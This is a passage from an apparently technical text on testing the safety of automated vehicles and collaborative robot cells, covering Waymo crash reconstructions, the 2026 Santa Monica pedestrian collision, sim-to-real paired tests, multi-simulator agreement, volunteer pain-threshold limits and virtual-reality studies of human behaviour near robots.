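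Later work has also found practical problems with the sampling. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, ran a related method 100 times on the same simulated vehicle and got 100 different estimates. The method appears to be an earlier one from Feng's group, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the 2023 version, and some variation is normal in random sampling. More seriously, the number of tests varied widely and unpredictably, up to nearly 90,000 for one vehicle but only about 4,000 for another.

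The tests stopped when the calculated precision reached a threshold, but Capito and colleagues point out that reaching it does not guarantee a good estimate. As with the falling object in the robot cell, an estimate can look precise because an important kind of failure hasn't appeared yet. Capito and colleagues propose fixing the number of tests in advance and rounding the estimates so that repeated trials usually agree. That would help a regulator who needs two laboratories to reach the same verdict, but if both used the same wrong traffic model, they would agree on a wrong rate.

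### Replaying fatal crashes

A developer can start from real crashes instead of inventing dangerous traffic. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with the 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where Waymo then ran its driverless service. Of these, 72 met their conditions, which included an ordinary passenger vehicle, a usable map and a speed limit of at most 45 miles per hour.

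An outside engineering firm reconstructed the movements of everyone involved from police reports, photographs and, where available, data recorders or surveillance footage. The firm didn't know who would use the reconstructions or why. Waymo's researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with the company's February 2021 software, including simulated sensors. The software replaced the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, in 52 of the 91 simulations and the responder, who had to react to that move, in the other 39.

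Replacing the driver in a simulated crash changes the timing. If the original driver was speeding, a car that keeps to the limit might reach the junction after the danger has passed and avoid the crash for that reason alone. Scanlon and colleagues therefore positioned Waymo's car so that it would collide if it took no avoiding action. They also assumed that the other driver would not brake or swerve. Where the timing of an amber light was uncertain, they tried every half-second and kept the worst result. These choices make the test harder for Waymo's software.

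The software avoided all 52 crashes when simulated in the initiator's role. In the responder's role, it avoided 82%, made 10% less severe and left 8% unchanged, which works out to 32, 4 and 3 crashes. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that the software avoided or mitigated the crash in all 20 simulations involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

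The software's perfect score as initiator is not very surprising, because it is designed not to run red lights or speed, and it can't be drunk. Because of sampling error, it could still fail in up to 5.6% of a much larger set of crashes, at 95% confidence, if these 52 were a random sample of that set. Scanlon and colleagues ran only one version of each crash and did not study uncertainty in the reconstructions or in the software's performance. If an original driver was really going 5 miles per hour faster than the police report implies, for example, the software might have had less time to react.

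The results can't be turned into an accident rate. The sample contains only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, so it can't include situations that people handle easily but the software does not. In the notation of importance sampling, $q(x)$ is zero for those situations. The freeway closures that Waymo's cars later drove into are a plausible example. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not represent the crashes unique to a widely deployed automated car, and advise against treating the results as a comprehensive estimate of its effect on safety.

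### If the safety driver had not intervened

Waymo has also simulated what would have happened on its test drives if the software had kept driving when a safety driver took control to avoid a crash, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. This method excludes needless takeovers, which inflate disengagement counts, because in those cases the simulated car continues without hitting anything.

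Waymo recorded 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones in 6.1 million miles of autonomous driving in 2019, all with a low risk of injury. The actual contacts alone give a rate of 3.0 per million miles, and the two kinds together give 7.7. More than half of the combined rate therefore depends on assumptions about how other people would have behaved. If a car drifts towards a Waymo car and the safety driver swerves, the engineers know what the other driver did after the swerve, but not what that driver would have done without it. Whether the simulation produces a contact depends on whether the other driver is assumed to correct in time. Driving more miles would make the rate of actual contacts more precise, but the simulated contacts would still depend on the same assumption.

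### A simulated human for comparison

The fatal-crash study compared Waymo's software with the drivers who had crashed, many of them impaired according to the police. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a later study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses a more demanding comparison. Its human model, NIEON, represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. Scanlon and colleagues note that no such consistently attentive driver exists. The model calculates when this driver would respond in each situation, then how they would brake and steer.

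In 16 of the reconstructed crashes, Waymo's car was the responder and needed an urgent manoeuvre. It avoided 12 of the collisions, and a model of an ideally attentive human driver avoided 10. The car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%. A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be due to chance, but matching such a driver would already be a good result.

The comparison covers only the emergency itself. The human model starts with everything that Waymo's car did beforehand, including its speed, so any difference comes from the reaction. This leaves out much of good driving. Waymo's car avoided 32 crashes as responder, 12 with an urgent manoeuvre and 20 without one, for instance by slowing down early. The model can't show whether a human driver would have been more or less careful than the car before an emergency.

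### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video from the car and the school, reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, passed in front of it and crossed quickly from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

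Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. It also says that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The initial speed is well supported, since the NTSB also gives 17. The impact speed is Waymo's figure, presumably from the car's recordings, and the NTSB's account doesn't include one. The figure of 14 miles per hour comes only from the model. Waymo doesn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON. If it is NIEON, the simulated human also approached at 17 miles per hour.

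A rough calculation shows how much the comparison depends on that speed. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, Waymo's car takes 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour, and the modelled human takes 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14. The human therefore starts to brake 2.3 metres later, a delay of 0.3 seconds. With the same delay but an approach speed of 10 miles per hour, the human would need 2.8 metres to react and stop. They would avoid the collision, stopping 0.8 metres short of the girl, assuming that she appears when the car is at the same distance.

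Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, objected in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off, or taken another route, and would not have needed an emergency stop. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he applies the same reasoning to companies that describe a crash as physically unavoidable.

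The objection is a sound criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't establish that human drivers slow to 10 miles per hour on that street. The limit at the point of impact was 25, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone, and some parents in a hurry may well drive faster than 17. Recording speeds there during drop-off on ordinary school days would show how fast people drive. Simulating the encounter over that range of speeds would give a distribution of outcomes for human drivers, including the ones who never hit her. Running Waymo's current comparison a million times would not, because every run would start at the same speed. Peer review of the model also doesn't establish that the inputs for this collision were right.

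The federal investigations concern the car's behaviour before the emergency as well as during it. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, whether it complied with speed limits, and how it acted after the impact. The Straits Times mentioned that investigation in November 2026 without reporting an outcome. The NTSB is also investigating, and its preliminary account gives no probable cause.

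Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. NHTSA has asked Waymo for much more, including every simulation and assessment of the incident and the company's criteria and conclusions. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders can't check the approach speed or reaction time behind the 14 mph figure.

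## The same system tested in simulation and in reality

More simulated runs cannot reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. To find such errors, engineers have to run paired tests, in which they put the same system through the same scenario in the simulator and in reality, then compare the results.

Researchers have worked more on narrowing the reality gap than on measuring it. Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies of the gap from 4,195 publications on automated driving. Of these, 179 (76%) propose a way to narrow the gap, and 103 of those 179 do not measure it.

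Many of the 235 studies compare simulation with reality, but few compare safety. While 107 report measures of sensor data and 96 report measures of driving behaviour, only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight report pass-or-fail results or disengagement rates. Only three studies measure sensor data, driving behaviour, safety outcomes and vehicle dynamics together. A study that measures only sensor data can't show that the car brakes when it should, even if it shows that simulated camera images look right. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may not change a car's behaviour, while a small timing error can change the result of a test in which the car barely stops in time.

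Developers may have better evidence that they haven't published. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it leaves out industrial reports. Outsiders can rarely recalculate the published results, because 188 of the studies report no public code, data or other material.

### Real parts do not guarantee a real result

The six components that Lambertenghi and colleagues classify as real or simulated in a car test all have counterparts in the robot cell.

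| Component | In a car test | In the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road layout and weather | Layout of the cell and lighting |
| Actors | Other vehicles and pedestrians | The operator |
| Perception | Sensors and the data they deliver | The camera and its images |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position | The arm's estimate of its own position |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes and the resulting motion | Motors, brakes and the resulting motion |
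| Control | The computer and the driving software | The controller and its software |

In this scheme "real" describes content, so a recorded street scene counts as real perception even if nobody operated a car for the study. In 55 of the studies, all the content on the real side of the comparison was real, but five of these used only recordings. A recording can be used to check whether a network recognises a hand, but not for a closed-loop test.

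Using physical equipment in a simulated test can mislead in a similar way. A real arm may stop for every hand that a simulated camera shows it, but the network may still miss a real hand. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore warn that including real content does not establish that simulated and physical tests lead to the same conclusion.

### Four possible outcomes

To find out whether the verdicts agree, engineers can sort the scenarios of a paired test into four groups and count them.

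| | Unsafe in reality | Safe in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in simulation** | $a$: confirmed failure | $b$: false alarm |
| **Safe in simulation** | $c$: false confidence | $d$: confirmed pass |

Two error rates follow from these counts:

$$\text{rate of false confidence} = \frac{c}{c+d}, \qquad \text{rate of false alarm} = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The rate of false confidence is the share of simulated passes that turn out to be unsafe in reality. The rate of false alarm is the share of simulated failures that turn out to be safe. The table also gives the quantity that the earlier bound on accident rates required, the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces:

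$$s = \frac{a}{a+c}.$$

Engineers often test only the simulated failures on the real machine, because those look most worth checking. One such check is dimming the lights in the sorting cell to see whether a simulated violation recurs. It gives $a$ and $b$ but no information about $c$.

Suppose the engineers simulate 1,000 scenarios and find 20 unsafe. They repeat those 20 in the real cell, and 15 are unsafe there too, so 25% of the simulator's warnings were false alarms. These tests don't show how many real failures the simulator missed. It found all of them if the other 980 scenarios are safe in reality, but only 15 of 75, or 20%, if 60 of those scenarios are unsafe. To tell these cases apart, the engineers have to run on the real machine some of the scenarios that passed in simulation, even though most of those runs will be uneventful.

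### A pedestrian who hesitates

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues took some tests that had failed in simulation and some that had passed, and repeated them on a closed track at GoMentum Station in California. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops partway and then walks on.

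They built a simulated copy of the site and ran 1,294 versions of the encounter, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and for how long. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres ahead of the centre, so a pedestrian directly in front of the car would be only 0.4 metres from the bumper at that threshold. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe.

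Fremont and colleagues then chose seven versions for the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but had timings close to those of unsafe versions, and two had been safe with no unsafe versions with similar timings. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and the team completed 23 runs.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in simulation** | 5 | 3 |
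| **Safe in simulation** | 1 | 14 |

The false alarm rate was 37.5% (3 in 8), and the false confidence rate was 6.7% (1 in 15). One of the five confirmed failures was a collision with the dummy. Simulation clearly helped the team find dangerous tests, because only 2% of the versions were unsafe in simulation and more than half of the track runs of those versions were unsafe.

When the track results are reweighted to represent all the simulated versions, the simulator reproduced only an estimated 16% of the real failures. The raw count, 5 of 6, is much higher because the team deliberately took a large share of its track runs from the small unsafe group. That group makes up 2% of the simulated versions, and 5 of its 8 track runs failed, so it would contribute real failures in about 1.3% of encounters. The safe group makes up the other 98%, and 1 of its 15 track runs failed, so it would contribute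 about 6.5%. The safe group's failure rate is low, but it accounts for most of the real failures because nearly every scenario passes in simulation.

The 16% is not a reliable estimate either. Ten of the 15 track runs in the safe group, including the one that failed, came from versions close to unsafe ones, so the true rate of false confidence is probably lower than 1 in 15. A single failure in 15 runs is also compatible with any rate from about 0.2% to 32%. As the rate rises across that range, the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces falls from 88% to 4%. The experiment supports using simulation to find failures, but it provides little evidence about how many failures the simulator misses.

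In the one case of false confidence, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, farther than in one of the two versions the team considered clearly safe. On the track, the real car came within 1.94 metres. An engineer who had retested only the simulated runs with the smallest distances could have missed this case.

### When repeated runs disagree

Part of the disagreement in a paired test is ordinary variation. One of the two versions that failed in simulation was unsafe in two of its four track runs. Suppose a perfect simulator gave that version the same 50% chance of being unsafe. If the chance of an unsafe run is $p$ in both places, a single simulated run and a single real run disagree with probability

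$$2p(1-p),$$

which is 50% when $p$ is 50%. Half of the comparisons would look like simulator errors although the simulator had none. The remedy is to repeat each scenario in both places and compare the shares of unsafe runs. Fremont and colleagues repeated the track runs but took each simulated verdict from a single run, so their table mixes simulator error with variation.

In five track runs of the same test, the closest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. The team started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so the timing of some runs probably differed from the simulation. A "false alarm" could therefore mean that the dummy started a second late.

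To remove the timing differences, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. They scored the difference between two paths by the worst deviation, counting one metre of displacement or one second of delay as 1. The simulated paths differed from the real one by 5 to 11 but from one another by only 1 to 4, so repeating the simulation would not have closed the gap. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model the effect of a slight uphill slope.

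The simulator was deterministic, so identical inputs gave identical results, and the differences among the five simulated runs must have come from the driving software or its connection to the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it "flakiness" when a simulator gives different results in repeated runs, and they note that it makes the reality gap harder to measure but isn't part of it. For a safety engineer, variation can also be a finding. If the arm in the robot cell stops in nine out of ten identical runs, the tenth may show that its software is sensitive to tiny timing differences, which will occur in the factory too.

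### Errors in both directions

A simulator can understate one kind of hazard and overstate another. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) found this in *Mind the Gap!*, using a physical car at one-sixteenth scale and a simulated copy. Three neural networks each steered the car around a closed, indoor-style track without traffic. The researchers matched the simulated camera to the real one and calibrated the steering so that the same command turned the wheels by the same angle.

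With undisturbed images, the steering commands in simulation and in reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars followed measurably different paths. Comparing only the commands would therefore have made the simulator look accurate.

Stocco and colleagues then disturbed the camera images in 642 simulated tests. Corruptions of a kind that can arise by accident caused more failures, and worse ones, on the physical car than in the simulator. Adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to mislead a network, caused more failures in the simulator than on the physical car. The simulator therefore understated the risk from accidental corruption and overstated the risk from deliberate attacks, so a single correction factor could not have fixed both errors.

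The physical car had no sensor for its position on the track, so Stocco and colleagues estimated the position from its camera images, using a network trained on simulated images restyled to look real. Their measurement of the gap between simulation and reality therefore depended partly on the simulator, although they compared the estimates with positions marked by people. Results from a small car on a track without traffic are also limited evidence about full-size cars.

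Stocco and colleagues suggest that engineers could halve the number of physical runs by concentrating on tests where the steering networks' own uncertainty estimates are high in simulation. But a network may be confident in the simulator and still fail in reality, and engineers would then skip the test that could reveal its false confidence. Running a random sample of the skipped tests would show how often this happens.

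### One pedestrian detector in two simulators

Comparing simulators with each other is easier than comparing them with reality. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues connected the same pedestrian detector to two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The detector warns a driver when someone is in danger in front of the car. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to look for near misses and collisions in which the detector failed to notice the pedestrian.

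The search found such cases in both simulators. But when Borg and colleagues ran the same scenarios in both, the results differed notably in which tests violated the safety requirement and in how the car and pedestrian moved. The only consistent diagnosis was that the detector was likely to fail when the car travelled faster than 72 kilometres per hour. An engineer who had used only one simulator would have found more weaknesses, some of them specific to that simulator.

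The connection to Pro-SiVIC lost about a fifth of the messages, so Borg and colleagues ran each scenario there 20 times and kept the most frequent result. This was a reasonable way to filter out a connection fault, and they found that the lost messages did not affect the results. Keeping the most frequent result would be dangerous as a general rule for safety tests, because a scenario in which the arm struck the operator in nine of 20 runs would count as safe.

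Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators, but their experiment included no real car. When the simulators disagreed, at least one was wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, and both could have been wrong even when they agreed.

### Requiring simulators to agree

Some researchers trust a simulated failure only if other simulators show it too. How many real failures this rule discards depends on whether the simulators make the same mistakes. Suppose two simulators each reproduce 70% of the real failures.

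| | Real failures that both simulators show | Real failures that at least one shows |
|---|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 49% | 91% |
| They make the same errors | 70% | 70% |

If the simulators' errors are independent, engineers who count a failure only when both simulators report it miss 51% of the real failures instead of 30%. But they get fewer false alarms, because if each simulator wrongly fails 10% of the safe scenarios, both wrongly fail only 1% of them. Engineers who count a failure from either simulator miss only 9% of the real failures but wrongly reject 19% of the safe scenarios. For a machine that can injure someone, the second rule is usually better, provided the engineers have time to investigate the false alarms.

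Comparing two simulators can't reveal errors they share. If both simulators of the robot cell leave out the camera delay described earlier, both will show some runs as safe that are unsafe in reality.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) offers some evidence for combining simulators. In tests of a lane-keeping network, two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone. The method prioritised failures on which both agreed. But the study checked its predictions against a digital twin, a simulation closely modelled on a particular car, so the result shows that two simulators can help predict failures in a third. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise note that neither this study nor a related one establishes that simulators which agree with each other also agree with physical tests.

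### The right answer for the wrong reason

Even when the simulated and real verdicts match, the causes may differ. Fremont and colleagues replayed the data from their six unsafe track runs to find out what had gone wrong. In the run that ended in a collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run of the same test, it detected the dummy but alternated between giving way and trying to pass. Both runs matched the simulated verdict of "unsafe", but fixing the second problem would have left the detection fault in place.

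Passing in both simulation and reality is more worrying, because nobody then has a reason to investigate. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, which Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues submitted for publication in 2026, describes a way to check whether a network relies on the same evidence in a real image and its synthetic counterpart. For each image, an algorithm searches for a small change that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The researchers treat the places where it has to alter the image most as the evidence behind the output. They then compare maps of these places for the real and synthetic images.

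The study used 96 street photographs, ten image generators that each produced a synthetic counterpart for every photograph, and three networks, which estimated the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons, or 14.8%, the synthetic image scored well on appearance and on the network's output but poorly on the evidence the network used. If the two kinds of score had been unrelated, the expected share would have been 13.5%, so a good score on appearance and output did not make a poor match in the evidence less likely. The study defined "well" and "poorly" by ranking the comparisons against one another, so the 14.8% is not the rate at which the networks used the wrong evidence.

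To check that the method can detect a genuine shift, Safaei and colleagues trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image. They trained a second copy with the same kind of patch, but its brightness was unrelated to the steering angle, so that copy had to keep using the road. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The copies were therefore indistinguishable by their outputs, but the first copy's evidence map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, while the second copy's map showed no such concentration.

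The method has limits that matter for safety work. When Safaei and colleagues used a second technique to find the evidence, the two techniques agreed closely for the drivable area but hardly at all for steering and lane lines. The tests also used single images, so they don't show whether a shift in evidence would change how a car drives. The researchers present the method as a diagnostic and say that a good score does not prove safety.

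In the robot cell, the method could flag a network that detects a real hand by the outline of the fingers but a simulated hand by the sharp edge of the sleeve, even if both detections are correct and lead to a safe stop. The engineers would then know to test the network on simulated operators with short sleeves before relying on its passes in simulation.

### Would better graphics close the gap?

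More realistic images should help when a failure depends on what the camera captures. Research has concentrated on this part of the problem. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 84 deal only with perception, 21 deal only with actuation, and none deal with localization.

The paired tests suggest that image realism is often not the main difficulty. Fremont and colleagues scanned their test site in enough detail to reproduce bumps and cracks in the road, and the simulated car still took a different path from the real one. They attribute four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk, and one to a failure to detect the pedestrian. More lifelike camera images would not have prevented the detection failure, because Apollo detected obstacles with a laser scanner.

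Safaei and colleagues provide some direct but mixed evidence on images. On street scenes that the generators had not trained on, closer matches in appearance had a correlation of about 0.4 with closer matches in evidence for the drivable-area network. There was almost no relationship for steering and lane lines. The comparison tests realism only indirectly, because they measured appearance against a computer-rendered version of each scene.

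More realistic images also can't correct a timing error, such as the missing camera delay. An engineer with a limited budget may learn more by timing the real camera and measuring the real brakes than by buying better graphics.

### A paired test for the robot cell

The car experiments of 2020 and 2021 used software that is now old. Fremont and colleagues, for instance, ran a version of Apollo from January 2019. The error rates from these experiments are a poor guide to current systems, but the methods still apply. The newer robot-arm tests by Peng and colleagues, described earlier, are better in one respect. The team repeated every combination in both simulation and reality, so they could compare rates instead of single verdicts. But none of the paired tests described so far involved a person working with a robot.

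For the sorting cell, the engineers could draw scenarios at random from those that passed in simulation and run them on the real arm with a dummy hand. If 60 runs produce no violation, the rate of false confidence is at most about 5%, by the same $3/n$ rule. Reducing that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs, or a feasible 50 hours at one run a minute. A limit of one in a million would take 3 million runs, or almost six years without a break. Paired tests can therefore show that a simulator is often wrong, but they can't directly show that it is almost never wrong about rare failures. Statistical methods that combine a few pairs with many simulated runs can reduce the number of real runs needed.

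If the verdicts differ, the engineers can look for the cause by replacing one simulated component at a time with the real one. They might first connect the real camera and keep the arm simulated, then connect the real arm and simulate the camera. If the verdict changes only when the real camera is present, the simulated images or their timing are probably at fault. This method won't find every error. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that components that match reality separately can still behave differently together, for example because of timing and feedback.

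The engineers also need to keep the test runs separate from any runs they used to tune the simulator, since a simulator will match the data it was tuned to fit. The results apply only to the system they tested, so they have to repeat the comparison as the network in the sorting cell keeps learning.

A dummy hand makes these tests safe, but it moves only as the engineers programmed it. A real operator might pull back when the arm swings towards them, freeze, or reach in faster to save a falling object. A simulator could match every run with the dummy and still predict these reactions incorrectly.

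## Whether simulated people behave like real people

The worker is part of the system under test because their movements may depend on what the arm does, whereas a box on the conveyor belt follows the same path regardless. If the arm swings fast, the worker may step back, which clears the safety zone and allows the arm to go even faster. If the arm keeps stopping, the worker may learn to reach in during the pauses.

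### Four kinds of simulated worker

Engineers can choose among four kinds of human model, meaning the rules or learned program that decide how a simulated person moves and reacts.

| Human model | Data behind it | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assumption, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second | A value laid down in a standard | The arm stops in time for anyone who approaches no faster than that |
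| Script of the correct routine | The work instructions for the cell | The arm keeps its distance while the worker follows instructions |
| Model learned from recordings | Movements of particular people in a particular place | Similar people behave this way about this often, in the situations where someone has checked the model |
| Adversarial model, built to provoke hazards | The reach of a human body and a list of possible actions or errors | A hazard exists in the simulated cell |

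A fixed speed is simple to use, but real people can exceed it. Raising the person's speed from 1.6 to 2 metres per second, the highest speed in Camilli and colleagues' test conditions, would add 16 centimetres to the protective separation distance calculated earlier. That is more than the 10-centimetre margin.

Huck and colleagues warn that critical hazards can stay hidden when engineers script simulated people to behave only as expected, and note that safety standards explicitly require engineers to consider erroneous behaviour too. They search work routines on the assumption that most real errors are only a few steps away from the correct sequence. This is a sensible guide to where to look first, but the number of mistakes in a sequence doesn't measure how likely that sequence is. Skipping the wait for the driverless cart and waiting twice each count as one mistake, although a worker in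 a hurry is much more likely to skip the wait.

Huck and colleagues say they take the human model as given, and nothing in it makes the simulated worker pull back when the robot arm comes close. This hardly matters for finding hazards, because the search can try a slower worker in the next run, but it would matter for estimating how often people get hurt, since some real workers would pull back in time.

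### Contact limits from volunteers' pain

Engineers also need to know how hard a simulated arm may touch the simulated worker. ISO/TS 15066 allows contact up to the onset of pain and lists limits for 29 points on the body. Many of the pressure limits come from a University of Mainz experiment described in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. DGUV, the German accident insurance organisation, paid for the work. The researchers pressed a small plunger against the 29 points on each of 100 healthy volunteers, slowly increasing the force until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers were aged 18 to 66 and included 57 men and 40 metal workers.

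Thresholds varied widely between people. The median at the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand was 58 newtons, about the weight of a 6-kilogram object. A tenth of the thresholds were below 35 newtons and a tenth were above 102.

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) explains that the limits for this kind of contact use the 75th percentile of the measured pressures. About three quarters of the thresholds lie below that pressure, so a simulated contact just inside the limit would still hurt most people slightly.

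The Mainz plunger had a small face with rounded edges and pressed slowly, as a robot might when clamping a hand. For impacts and blunt surfaces, the standard relied on provisional values estimated from the literature. To replace these values, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. They used a similar plunger for clamping and a pendulum for impacts, released from increasing heights until the volunteer said "stop". For the abdomen, for example, they propose limits of 60 newtons for blunt clamping and 90 newtons for a blunt impact.

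They also repeated the Mainz type of test on a control group of eleven people, and the Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as the control group's. For the abdomen, the 90th percentile was 335 newtons per square centimetre in Mainz and 49 in the control group. The control group was small, but another team's tests on 90 men gave pressures only about 20% higher than its results on average. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also reports pain beginning below the limits in the standard. If the Mainz pressures are too high, a simulator that applies those limits will pass contacts that hurt more than the standard is meant to allow.

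Both samples leave people out. DGUV warns that the Mainz results don't readily transfer to sick people, and in the later study Behrens and colleagues tested the chest muscle only on men. Physicians also ruled out tests on the neck muscle in that study because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions, so Behrens and colleagues estimated the neck limits by multiplying the temple limits by 1.2.

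Nobody can measure serious injury this way, because the volunteer ends each test at the first slight pain. The Mainz researchers saw 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, and Behrens and colleagues saw no injuries at all. Early results from other volunteer studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the pain threshold. Tests on animals and dead bodies often use loads that would typically be fatal, which leaves little evidence about the loads in between. An engineer can therefore compare a simulated force of 200 newtons with a pain limit but can't use these data to estimate the probability that it would break a finger.

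The limits may change. Work on a new international document about them began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards institute.

### People beside real and virtual robots

Behrens and colleagues strapped their volunteers in place, covered their eyes and played nature sounds through headphones, partly to keep them from tensing their muscles before the blow. A worker who sees a robot arm coming may tense, duck or pull away. To study these reactions, researchers need volunteers who can move freely near a robot, and virtual reality lets volunteers do so without danger. The results are useful for a human model only if people behave in a headset as they do beside a real robot.

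*Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023) compared how closely 30 people followed a wheeled guide robot around a small art gallery. Some followed the real robot, some wore a virtual reality headset, and the rest steered through the gallery on a screen with a gamepad. On the way to the first painting, people stayed an average of 0.74 metres from the robot in the real gallery, 0.98 metres in the headset and 1.98 metres on the screen. By the fifth painting, the real and headset distances differed by a centimetre. Unfamiliarity with the gamepad probably explains part of the screen result, since people who had never used one kept a larger and more variable distance.

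The initial difference of 24 centimetres between the real robot and the headset is more than twice the margin in the separation calculation. Two other experiments found a difference in the same direction. *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics Between Virtual Reality and the Real World* (Li, van Almkerk and colleagues, 2019) tested a humanoid robot called Pepper and its virtual copy, and people let the real one come closer. In *Assessing perceived discomfort and proxemic behavior*, 32 people kept a greater comfort distance from a humanoid shown in augmented reality than from the real robot.

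People kept farther from the virtual robot than from the real one, possibly because it made them more uncomfortable, as Li and colleagues suggest. A simulated worker modelled on people in headsets might therefore stay too far from a robot arm and make the arm seem safer than it is. But all three experiments used service robots, and people may behave differently beside a factory arm.

Headsets also affect how people walk. *Behavior Analysis of Human Locomotion in the Real World and Virtual Reality* (Agethen, Sekar and colleagues, 2018) analysed 18 kilometres of walking for use in planning factories and found effects of up to 13% on measures including walking speed and the clearance people kept. If a headset slowed someone from 1.6 metres per second by 13%, a model based on the slower speed would understate the distance they normally cover in 0.4 seconds by about 8 centimetres. Engineers could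 correct for these differences using the equations that Agethen and colleagues fitted to them.

There is less evidence on how people react. According to *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication*, people in earlier virtual-reality studies found sudden movements of a robot arm threatening, although the arm couldn't touch them. But most participants in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* felt safe with a virtual robot, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the trust they reported. An engineer couldn't use either finding to predict how quickly a worker's hand would move away from a real arm.

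Weistroffer and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Acceptability of Human-Robot Co-Presence on Assembly Lines*, studied a setting closer to the robot cell. They had car industry operators work beside a real robot and a virtual one, and recorded the operators' heart rate and skin conductance. According to a summary in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), people completed more tasks beside the real robot and felt a greater need to adapt their behaviour to it.

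Dallas and colleagues' own experiment shows that people can score similarly in real and simulated settings while behaving differently. Their 28 participants guarded computer servers in two buildings, helped by patrolling robots. Half walked around the real buildings, and half moved through an on-screen copy at their own measured walking speed. Neither performance nor trust differed significantly between the groups. But people in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the cameras, while those at the screen patrolled more often. In interviews, people in the real buildings tended to describe the robots as limited tools, and one called them "glorified security cameras", while those at the screen more often described them as assistants. The researchers knew which group each person belonged to when they analysed the interviews.

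Equal performance may be enough for a study of teamwork but not for a safety test, because someone who patrols spends more time near the robots than someone who stays in another room. A human model built from the screen group would get the time spent near the robots wrong even if it reproduced every performance score.

### The same direction or the same numbers

Driving-simulator researchers have long faced this problem, and they distinguish two kinds of validity. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if people produce the same numbers in it as on the road. It has relative validity if a change, such as drinking alcohol, affects the measure similarly in both, even though the numbers differ.

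Relative validity may be enough to compare two designs of the robot cell. A headset study can show whether people step back further from a fast arm than from a slow one, provided the order is the same in reality. Setting the size of the safety zone requires absolute validity, because the controller needs a distance in metres.

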